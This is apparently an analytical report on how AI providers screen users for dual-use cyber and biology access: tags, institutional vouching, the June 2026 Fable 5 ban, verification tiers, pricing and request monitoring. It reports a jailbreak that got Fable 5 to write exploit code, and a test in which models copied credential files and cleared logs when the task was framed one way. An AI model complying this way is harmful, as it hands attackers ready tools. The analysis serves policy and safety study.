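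Tagging also has drawbacks. It treats people with the same income differently, misses poor people who lack the tag, and gives others a reason to acquire the tag if they can.

If a provider refuses everyone with some attribute, such as a particular nationality or employer, the false rejection rate is the share of honest users who have it, and the detection rate is the share of malicious users who have it. When the two shares are equal, the rule does no better than refusing people at random.

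Suppose that 60% of the honest applicants and 80% of the malicious ones in the earlier example are foreign nationals. Refusing all foreign nationals would stop 80 attackers and turn away 59,940 honest people. With $200,000 of harm per attacker and $500 of value per honest user, the rule would prevent $16 million of harm and lose $30 million of value. Foreign nationality is 1.33 times as common among attackers as among honest users, but in this example refusing a group is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 2.5.

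A stronger correlation would not fix the rule. Even if every attacker were foreign, the ratio would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67. An attribute that most honest users share cannot be strong evidence that someone is an attacker, however common it is among attackers.

The nationality rule beats both open access and closure only when each attacker does between about $375,000 and $1 million of harm. At $2 million per attacker, for example, the 20 malicious citizens whom the rule admits would do $40 million of harm, twice the value that the honest citizens create, so the provider would do better to close the model. Even between $375,000 and $1 million, the screen from the earlier example, which caught 90% of attackers and refused 5% of honest users, would do far better than the nationality rule.

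A tag's errors also fall entirely on one group. A screen that refused 5% of honest users because of blurry photographs would spread its mistakes fairly widely, whereas a nationality rule burdens every honest foreign national and no honest citizen. Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked why US tax policy makes so little use of tags when the standard theory favours them. His answer is that most people care about more than total welfare. In a model that adds the principle of equal sacrifice to the usual goal, the best policy still redistributes substantially and accepts a tag for blindness, but it rejects tags for gender, race and height. The welfare formula in this report has no term for this kind of objection, so a society may be right to refuse a tag even when the formula favours it.

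### Institutions that vouch for their members

Tags can also be grounds for giving people access. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions vouch for scientists who want to use AI tools that design proteins or genomes. Screening software can compare a designed sequence with those of known pathogens, but it misses novel designs, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be dangerous. The proposal therefore adds a check on whether there is good reason to trust the person requesting the design.

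Feldman and colleagues model their approach on anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are, turn away people under sanctions, and then watch transactions for suspicious patterns. Egan and Heim had already borrowed from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposed that the US government require sellers of large-scale computing power to verify their customers and report or refuse risky ones. Feldman and colleagues apply the approach to individual researchers, in three layers.

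The first is institutional gatekeeping, in which a researcher applies through a university, hospital, government laboratory or company research division. The institution confirms the person's identity and role, checks government exclusion lists and vouches for the proposed use. The provider that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust and can demand more for riskier tools. It might require little for a small protein model but open a model that designs whole genomes only to institutions with a strong record of oversight, shown for example by a working biosafety committee.

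In the second layer, software compares each output with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The provider can freeze a flagged output while a person reviews it. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who develops influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the sequences fit the researcher's declared purpose and let the work continue. The same sequences from someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would be investigated more closely.

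In the third layer, the provider monitors each user over time for repeated flags or use that drifts from the declared research. A person, not software, must decide whether to suspend a user.

An institution's vouching for a researcher gives the provider more information than a passport does, because it includes a declared purpose reviewed by someone who knows the researcher. The institution also has an incentive to be truthful, since vouching carelessly puts its reputation and its members' access at risk. But that incentive is only as strong as the threat behind it. Cutting off a large university because of one person would deny access to thousands of honest researchers, and the university knows that the provider would hesitate to do it.

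Regulators can punish a bank that fails to check its customers, whereas Feldman and colleagues want providers to adopt their scheme voluntarily at first. The closest precedent they discuss, the Federal Select Agent Program, has legal force. US law determines which dangerous pathogens and toxins need control and who may never handle them. The Department of Justice assesses individuals, and registered laboratories control day-to-day access. The preprint also suggests that US research funders could make similar vetting for AI tools a condition of their grants.

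Scientists without an institution need a sponsor. A university could submit a request for a visiting scholar or independent researcher, vet the person and take responsibility for oversight. A start-up with no biosafety committee could also find a sponsor, or pay a third party to vouch for it. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a further signal of risk.

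That last step is doubtful. A university that sponsors an outsider takes on the blame for any misuse and gets little of the benefit, so it has reason to refuse honest strangers too. Refusal would then be a better sign that someone lacks connections than that they are dangerous. Anyone paid for each person they vouch for has the opposite incentive. Feldman and colleagues consider the burden on researchers minimal, because scientists already seek approval for laboratory work and grants. They also see little reason for people outside research to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. The argument about approvals is persuasive for scientists at large universities, but it doesn't apply to independent scientists, who have no approvals office.

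They acknowledge that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse the tools slowly enough to avoid notice. Like any access control, the scheme also requires the provider to run the model itself. There is little evidence on how well vouching would work in practice. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, notes that neighbouring fields verify users by institutional affiliation but that nobody has deployed this systematically for AI and biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise finds no binding verification regime for access to models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that funders cover some of the cost by offering free or cheap hosting to developers that manage access properly. That would help the small academic groups that build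 many of these tools and can't afford to run a vetting office.

### The June 2026 ban on foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government applied a nationality rule to two AI models, and Anthropic had no way to check nationality. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in its Glasswing programme for computer defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in hacking and Mythos 5 has fewer.

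Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available.

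According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The identity checks it had introduced in April would not have been enough, because it used them in few cases and many of the documents it accepts, such as driving licences, don't establish citizenship. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking even 100 million of them for five minutes each would have taken users more than 8 million hours in total.

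Business customers posed a different difficulty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that people also reach such models through company tools and automated agents, where the provider sees a request from a business and not the employee behind it. Giving a foreign employee in the United States access can count as an export (a "deemed export"), so a company's American address doesn't rule out an export. The firm believes this was the first time the US had used export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

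The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that the less capable models it tested could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the ban withheld little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it says the directive gave no details of the security concern that outsiders could weigh against it.

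Many security professionals agreed with the company. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter that 54 of them sent on 14 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They conceded that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. But they argued that other models, including Chinese ones, had equivalent abilities, that defenders were losing their best tools while adversaries advanced, and that the government should assess such risks openly and scientifically. One signatory, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, read an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). William Wright, who runs a security company and did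 not sign, thought the government's reaction suggested that the worries about the safeguards were real, but he objected to cutting off access so abruptly because it would cause chaos for any critical industries that used the model.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the less restricted of the two. On 26 June Lutnick cleared it for "certain trusted partners" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations. The government could approve a short list of known users far more easily than a public whose nationality nobody had recorded. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

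The settlement did not include a nationality check. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks certain requests, and says it stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company also admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Screening by the content of requests has thus replaced screening by nationality, and it hinders some honest users of every nationality.

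Anthropic published the privacy policy that included identity checks four days before the directive arrived. This is evidence against Techzine's suggestion at the time that the company might have added the checks to bring the models back.

### What each check costs

The vendor's fee is probably the smallest part of the cost of an identity check. Suppose a vendor charges $2 per check and the user's five minutes are worth $5. Checking all 100,000 applicants in the earlier example would then cost $0.7 million. If 3% of the honest applicants failed the check or gave up, the lost value would add $1.5 million. To justify the $2.2 million total, the check would have to keep out at least 11 of the 100 attackers. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a provider should look for savings by losing fewer honest users. Each percentage point of honest users lost costs about $0.5 million, as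 much as adding $5 to the cost of every check.

Some of those users can't pass however often they retake the photograph, because Anthropic's rules exclude people whose only documents are digital, expired or temporary, and anyone without a phone camera. KGI (2026), a Georgetown University institute, assessed ways of checking age online and concluded that every existing method, including government documents, falls short in accuracy or availability. It recommends offering several methods and letting people choose the more private one, so that someone who fails one check can try another. Offering several methods is harder for identity checks than for age checks, because a selfie may show that someone is an adult but not what their name is.

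Users also give up privacy. According to a third-party copy of the July policy at ConductAtlas, Anthropic may collect an image of the identity document and the details on it, a photo or video of the user, and facial geometry templates, which are measurements that software uses to recognise a face. European law gives such biometric data special protection. The policy describes taking part as voluntary, but the lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted by PPC Land, points out that consent is valid under European law only if people can refuse without negative consequences. Anthropic has not explained what happens to those who decline.

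Anthropic also gives users who are deciding whether to hand over a passport two different descriptions of who may see their data. It says on its help page that it shares identity data outside the company and its verification partners only when legally required to. The policy is broader and allows the company to share personal data with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, to deal with fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its terms.

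Stored documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder who breached a customer-service contractor might have obtained photos of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals from users who disputed a decision about their age. Appeals protect honest users from mistaken checks, but they require someone to keep the documents or collect them again, and to let staff look at them.

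This cost grows the longer a company keeps documents. If a stored record had a 1% chance of leaking each year and a leak cost its owner $500, each year of storage would add $5 to the cost of the check. After three years that would be $15, about twice the fee and the user's time combined. In April, Anthropic told users that Persona would delete their data within limits Anthropic had set, but didn't give a number of days. The later version of the page doesn't mention deletion. Deleting everything immediately would remove most of the risk, but the provider then couldn't recognise a banned person who came back under a new account. It could reduce the risk by keeping only what it needs to match a returning user and deleting the images once the appeal period ends.

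## Access tiers for verified professionals

A passport shows who someone is, but not whether they have a legitimate reason to write attack programs. Providers therefore also want to know what applicants do for a living before loosening a model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI offer security professionals several access tiers, each with its own permitted uses and entry requirements, and run similar schemes for biologists. Applicants choose a tier much as customers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model choose an insurance policy, except that the provider then checks whether they qualify.

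With several tiers, a provider can be stricter about some uses than others. Suppose an applicant has a 0.5% chance of being malicious. Defensive access would create $500 of value if the applicant is honest and do $50,000 of harm if not. Attack tools would add another $500 of value or $500,000 of harm. Granting defensive access alone gains about $250 on average, while adding the attack tools loses about $2,000. A provider that could only grant everything or nothing would have to refuse, so the applicant, who is probably honest, would be denied defensive access too.

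### When a tier keeps attackers out

Spence's two incentive constraints apply to each tier. Let C_H be what an honest professional spends, in money, time and privacy, to meet a tier's requirements, and let W_H be what the tier is worth to that person. C_M and W_M are the same amounts for a malicious user, so C_M is the mimicry cost. A tier separates the two types when

C_H < W_H and C_M > W_M.

A requirement can deter attackers even if faking it costs less than access is worth, because they may not be approved. An attacker who expects a 20% chance of approval will compare the cost of faking the requirement, C_M, with a fifth of the value of access, W_M.

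The value of a tier is what it adds to the applicant's other options, including the public model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it began letting the public use the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards still redirect requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and for exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to the company's Opus models. A team that only wants to find flaws in its own code therefore has less reason to apply for a tier than it had before the release.

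Much of what the tiers add is permission rather than ability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the company's specialised model as mainly more permissive than the ordinary one and not much more capable. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, and that Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. A refused applicant therefore mostly loses answers that a model already on sale could give.

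### Why a high price does not work

Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of access to a model that writes exploits is worth $20,000 to an established testing firm, $6,000 to a two-person firm and $50,000 to an extortion gang. A flat fee of $10,000 would exclude only the two-person firm, and a flat fee of $30,000 would exclude both firms but not the gang. To exclude the gang, the provider would have to charge more than $50,000, which would leave it with no customers.

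Suppose the provider drops the fee and instead asks for evidence of lawful testing work. The established firm already has the documents and spends $500 on the application. The two-person firm spends $5,000, mostly on better security for its own computers. The gang would have to buy an old company, recruit certified testers and invent some clients, which would cost $60,000. Only the two firms apply. If the provider then added $2,000 of paperwork for everyone, the two-person firm would drop out and nothing else would change.

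Prices are too low to deter a serious criminal. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. A job that reads 5 million tokens and writes half a million would cost $60. Mythos 5.2 costs less per token than the public paid for Fable 5.1 at its launch, so Anthropic is evidently not using price to limit access. OpenAI also warns customers that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its security tiers.

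A fee has some effect on attackers who need many accounts. Anthropic says that people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. A fee of $200 per account would cost someone with 5,000 accounts $1 million, but it would have little effect on a thief who needs only one account.

Price also screens honest users badly, because they decide whether to pay based on what access is worth to them, not on its value to society. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may earn nothing by fixing a flaw in it, so even a small fee could deter them, although the repair would protect millions of people. OpenAI and Anthropic subsidise such work instead. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to security teams, favouring those with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure (*Introducing Trusted Access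 for Cyber*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These subsidies need not attract attackers, because the companies choose recipients on grounds other than willingness to pay.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began by choosing its users itself. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other firms access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The project started with about 50 participants, and in June Anthropic added power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*). Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that wider release would need much more robust safeguards,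 which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had.

Meanwhile, Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access, under which its Opus and Sonnet models blocked less of the work of vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, introduced on 6 October. All three include Mythos models, but they differ in the kinds of work the safeguards allow. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page.

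| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, threat detection, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with teams whose core work is offensive | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
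| Number of users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and that they replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must be one a fake website cannot capture, and long-lived keys will no longer be acceptable.

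Red Team Access already has the stricter sign-in rule, and organisations must also use company accounts and devices, control outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide sign-in system and managed devices with protection against malware. Applicants for this tier must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

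The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A company's own testing team needs proof of an established security programme, such as an independent audit report or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show its skill with a tester's professional certificate, published work or a redacted test report. A government team needs all of this except proof of a security programme.

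A testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name: an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, authority to issue entries in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without any of these have a separate route. They must have registered at least a year ago and have public information about their services, at least two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

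In every tier, Anthropic bars mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Few honest professionals need a model's help with these. The rule against stated malicious intent can catch only attackers who are careless or candid enough to reveal it.

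### Whom each requirement costs least

The most useful evidence is what honest professionals have already produced for other reasons. A firm that has traded for a year can prove it with no extra work, while an attacker must have planned a year ahead or bought an existing company. A firm that reports software flaws for a living likewise needs no extra work to earn a CVE credit. Anthropic also prefers evidence that it can check with a third party, such as a certificate on the issuer's own page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A redacted report is much weaker evidence because the applicant writes it and decides what to leave out.

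When a provider accepts any one of several items, an attacker needs only the one that is easiest to obtain. For a testing firm, this may well be the CVE credit, which a skilled attacker could earn by reporting one real flaw and keeping quiet about others. The public can now use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, which should make these credits easier to earn for both honest and malicious applicants. But removing the option would mainly hurt small firms that have found real flaws and cannot afford an accreditation.

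Sign-in rules are mainly meant to stop attackers from bypassing the application by stealing an approved user's account. They do not separate honest applicants from malicious ones, because a thief can buy a security key as easily as a tester can. Large companies find the rules easiest to meet because they usually have staff to manage accounts and devices. Background checks address the separate risk that an honest company employs a dishonest tester.

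The limits on the number of users don't affect small teams, but a consultancy with 300 testers must decide which 75 get access. The limits reduce the harm that one mistaken approval can do, but they don't keep out a criminal group of five. Anthropic enforces them quite strictly on its developer console, where every organisation administrator counts as a user. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

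Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, so that it can look for misuse. This burdens members least when their work is not secret. A thief risks leaving evidence of a crime, but legitimate testers can also have reason to object, because they may be handling a bank's unrepaired flaws and have promised the bank confidentiality. Organisations already exempt from retention can keep that exemption within the programme for internal use. Anthropic is also preparing a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that stores the data in cloud facilities the customer controls.

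Approval delays probably favour attackers, who can apply weeks before a break-in, over companies that have just discovered an intrusion and need help that day. Anthropic reduces this problem by giving applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request. But organisations then risk little by asking for more access than they need, so their choice of tier reveals less about them than a choice of insurance policy would.

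To prevent approved firms from passing their access on to people who have not been vetted, Anthropic limits members to working on their own systems and doing independent research into flaws, unless it separately approves a service or product for customers. For example, a security company's staff may use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

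### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests refused, and the company invited selected researchers and teams to use more permissive models. According to Willison (2026), in April individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government ID, processed by Persona, which also checks documents for Anthropic.

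On 14 April, OpenAI added further tiers and gave users in the highest ones GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. The model could, for example, check compiled software for flaws without the source code. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

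In May, OpenAI illustrated the difference between the access levels by asking GPT‑5.5 for a working exploit of a known flaw in React, widely used software for building websites. With ordinary access, the model refused and offered ways to check for the flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server. OpenAI then asked GPT‑5.5 with trusted access and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT‑5.5 refused, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server.

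The tester from the first section could get the demonstration program at the middle level and would need the highest level only to run it against the company's real web server. The higher requirement for live servers is sensible because trying an exploit on one's own test server harms nobody. But a thief with middle-level access could take the finished exploit and run it against a live server without the model's help.

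OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and its tiers Blue and Red. As of late November 2026, Blue covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. It reduces refusals on GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna. Blue users still face the ordinary safeguards on newer general-purpose models, including GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Sol and GPT‑6.2 Astra.

Red covers authorised penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. It also reduces refusals on the newer models and gives every approved organisation access to the specialised GPT‑5.6 Cyber. The more advanced GPT‑6 Cyber needs another approval and, by default, accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses.

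Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and register at least one physical FIDO2 security key. Existing individual members had until 1 October to comply. OpenAI disables password logins and emailed or texted codes for these accounts, and a user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose access. A security key costs a thief no more than it costs a researcher, so requiring one doesn't meet the separation condition, but it makes accounts much harder to steal and somewhat less convenient to share.

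Persona runs a business check on each organisation, and OpenAI then does its own review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red requires single sign-on. After approval, an administrator must still grant access to particular people or projects. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
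|---|---|---|
| Levels above public access | Three | Two, plus separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber |
| Difference between tiers | Permitted work, with Mythos models in every tier | Permitted work and the models available for it |
| Highest tier for individuals | Defense Access | Blue |
| Basis for approving offensive work | A published list of evidence for each type of applicant | Identity, trust, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely |
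| Control over who uses it | Limits of 75 and 25 users in the two higher tiers | Administrators grant access by role or project |
| Data retention | Members must accept it unless they have an exemption | Zero retention needs a separate arrangement |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Outside Daybreak; OpenAI has a separate partner programme |

Which models a tier covers matters most to individuals. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Anthropic's best model with fewer blocks, while the same person at OpenAI gets fewer refusals only on somewhat older models. That restriction limits what a dishonest individual gains by passing OpenAI's check. Anthropic limits this gain only through the safeguards that remain at that tier, so its design depends more on how well they distinguish defensive from offensive requests.

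### Access for biologists

OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biological research, on 16 April 2026, at first only to approved business customers in the United States. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI opened access to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

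Unlike the security programmes' identity checks, the public-benefit test concerns the value of the research as well as the honesty of the researcher. In the welfare formula, it is meant to admit applicants with a high v as well as those with a low probability of malice. Honest organisations may find public benefit hard to prove, since basic research often has no obvious use at the start. They should find it easier to show good governance. A pharmaceutical company already has compliance staff, whereas someone planning a biological attack would have to build a convincing organisation from nothing.

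OpenAI requires an approved organisation to control which of its people use the model, and so relies on the organisation much as Feldman and colleagues propose. Here too, buying a subscription does not automatically bring access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, which also describes a separate plan for laboratories at US universities. For organisations that don't need the specialised model, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers a tier of its general-purpose models, again on condition that they describe themselves and their intended use.

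Anthropic created its Life Sciences Verification Program because the public versions of its best models withhold help with professional biology. The program grew out of a scheme, developed with the US government, for using Mythos models in the life sciences. Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled the scheme's first participants. By November, researchers could apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.2. Membership of the Cyber Verification Program does not help them, because it changes only the security safeguards.

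Access can be very valuable to an honest biologist. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Across 12 targets, nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. But a later comparison by Anthropic suggests that here too the tier helps more by lifting restrictions than by providing a more capable model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of protein design, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The tier's value for this kind of work therefore depends mostly on how much of it Opus's safeguards block.

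People with simpler questions need a more accurate public filter rather than an access tier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, after an update, biology questions caused about 85% fewer switches to a less capable model. The update mainly helped people asking about health or studying biology. Few of them would apply for verification to ask a routine question, such as what a blood test result means.

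### Why defenders might get more than the public

Differential access means giving defenders better tools than the public gets. The main argument for it is that attackers will eventually obtain dangerous abilities anyway, so a developer that withholds them from everyone leaves defenders unprepared. Attackers can wait for open-weight models to catch up, steal a restricted model or, if they work for a rich state, build their own.

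Suppose a software company using a new model needs 90 days to find a set of flaws in its software, repair them and distribute the repairs. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaws for up to 90 days. If the company receives it 60 days before attackers do, that period falls to 30 days. Once the head start exceeds 90 days, the extra time gives no further protection against these flaws and only excludes honest users.

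Anthropic intended Glasswing to give organisations time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported in October that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the reduction in risk was not yet sufficient. Finding flaws had become easier than ever, which suggests that the bottleneck is in checking and repairing them. A head start helps much less if the repairs aren't finished before it ends.

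The argument is stronger for some defenders than for others. A company that makes an operating system can protect all its users by fixing one flaw, so its v is very high. It also probably has the security to keep criminals from stealing its access. A small hospital can protect only itself and may be unable to act on what the model finds. But hospitals, schools and water utilities are frequent targets with little money for security, and a programme that serves only capable organisations could leave them further behind.

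A head start is useful only while attackers lack a substitute, so the case for differential access supports early access more strongly than permanent restrictions. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, early access for defenders was also the best option under more combinations of assumptions than permanently controlled access was.

### Small firms and people without credentials

The largest companies often have the strongest credentials, so programmes that reward credentials can help firms that are already ahead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders can use the best tools. It argues that competition in security used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. A start-up that cannot get access may lose customers to a rival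 that can, even if the start-up has better testers.

Fixed costs add to larger firms' advantage. If meeting a tier's requirements costs $10,000, a firm with 75 users pays about $133 per user, while a two-person firm pays $5,000 per user. This difference would remain even if the provider judged every application fairly.

It is reasonable to give some weight to a firm's reputation, because an established testing firm that helped a criminal could lose its whole business, while a company formed last month would lose very little. This risk deters misuse after approval, which a certificate does not. But it deters owners more than employees, and an honest new firm cannot offer the same assurance, however careful it is.

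OpenAI had addressed the objection in April, before Axios raised it, by promising clear, objective criteria for defenders "large and small". It also said it did not think anyone should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its current rules only partly fulfil that promise. Individuals can join Blue without belonging to a company, but they cannot apply for Red. OpenAI's decisions also depend partly on an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is hard to measure and easier for a large firm to demonstrate.

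Anthropic's answer is more specific because it publishes what a small firm can submit instead of an accreditation. Open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can also get Defense Access as individuals by passing an identity check and describing their work. A one-person company might qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recent CVE credit in its own name and meets the security requirements. Without that credit or an accreditation, it would not qualify, because the route for smaller firms requires two certified testers. An independent tester who has spent ten years on confidential client work, and so has no public discoveries, would therefore probably get only Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing.

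A provider can serve defenders who would never qualify for access, or never apply, by running the powerful model itself and handing over only the results. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask it for an exploit. In October Anthropic began offering free regular scans to open-source projects that sign up. It also started a programme that sends models and engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

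This comes closer to the insurers' menu than the tiers do, because a maintainer mostly wants the repair, while a thief wants a working exploit for somebody else's system. The separation is incomplete, since a thief could submit a copy of open-source code that other people run and learn from the suggested repair where the flaw is. The thief would then have to write the exploit without the model's help, which a skilled attacker could do and many others could not.

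## Reading requests and auditing accounts after admission

An application shows a provider what someone could prove when they applied. Every later request is further evidence of that person's intent. A provider that reads these requests can admit people it would otherwise have to refuse, because it can close an account that turns out to be dangerous.

### How each request changes the estimate

Suppose an anonymous user, who has a 0.1% chance of being malicious (odds of 1 to 999), asks for a working exploit for a known flaw. If malicious users make this request five times as often as honest ones, the odds rise to 5 to 999, or a chance of about 0.5%. Suppose also that the answer is worth $100 to an honest user, and that a malicious one would do $10,000 of harm with it on average. Under the admission rule, applied to a single answer, the provider should help if the chance of malice is below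 100/10,100, or about 1%, so it should write the exploit.

The user then asks for help running it against a hospital's live server and deleting the logs afterwards. If that request is 20 times as common among malicious users, the odds that the user is malicious rise to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, and the provider should refuse. If the user had asked for a repair instead, and honest users ask for repairs five times as often as malicious ones, the probability would have returned to 0.1%.

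Multiplying the odds like this works only if each request adds new evidence. A professional tester may ask for five exploits in a morning. A monitor that multiplied the odds by five each time would put the chance of malice at 76%, even though the first request already showed that the person works on exploits and the other four add little. The monitor has to compare the whole pattern of requests with what honest testers do.

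Monitoring lets a provider be more lenient at entry because it reduces the harm a malicious user can do. In the earlier example, a malicious user did $200,000 of harm and the provider had to refuse anyone with more than a 0.25% chance of being malicious. If the provider could close malicious accounts after they had done a fifth of that harm, h would fall to $40,000 and the threshold would rise to about 1.2%. But the provider would have to pay for the monitoring and would close some honest accounts by mistake.

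This doesn't help when one answer can do most of the harm, as in some areas of pathogen biology. Anthropic took the opposite approach there and released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It loosened the filter two months later.

*Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, recommends granting provisional access and having people review it periodically. It lists five responses to a risky request: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it after some verification, refuse it and monitor, or simply refuse it. Monitoring after a refusal is worthwhile because the request is evidence about the sender whether or not the model answers it.

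### Judging the request or the person who sends it

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Irregular, propose ignoring a user's stated purpose. To show why, they asked three leading models to copy files likely to contain passwords out of a company's cloud storage and then clear the logs. They gave each model the same task twice, with different introductions, and all three refused one version and carried out the other. A policy that depends on the introduction therefore mostly benefits people who know what to write.

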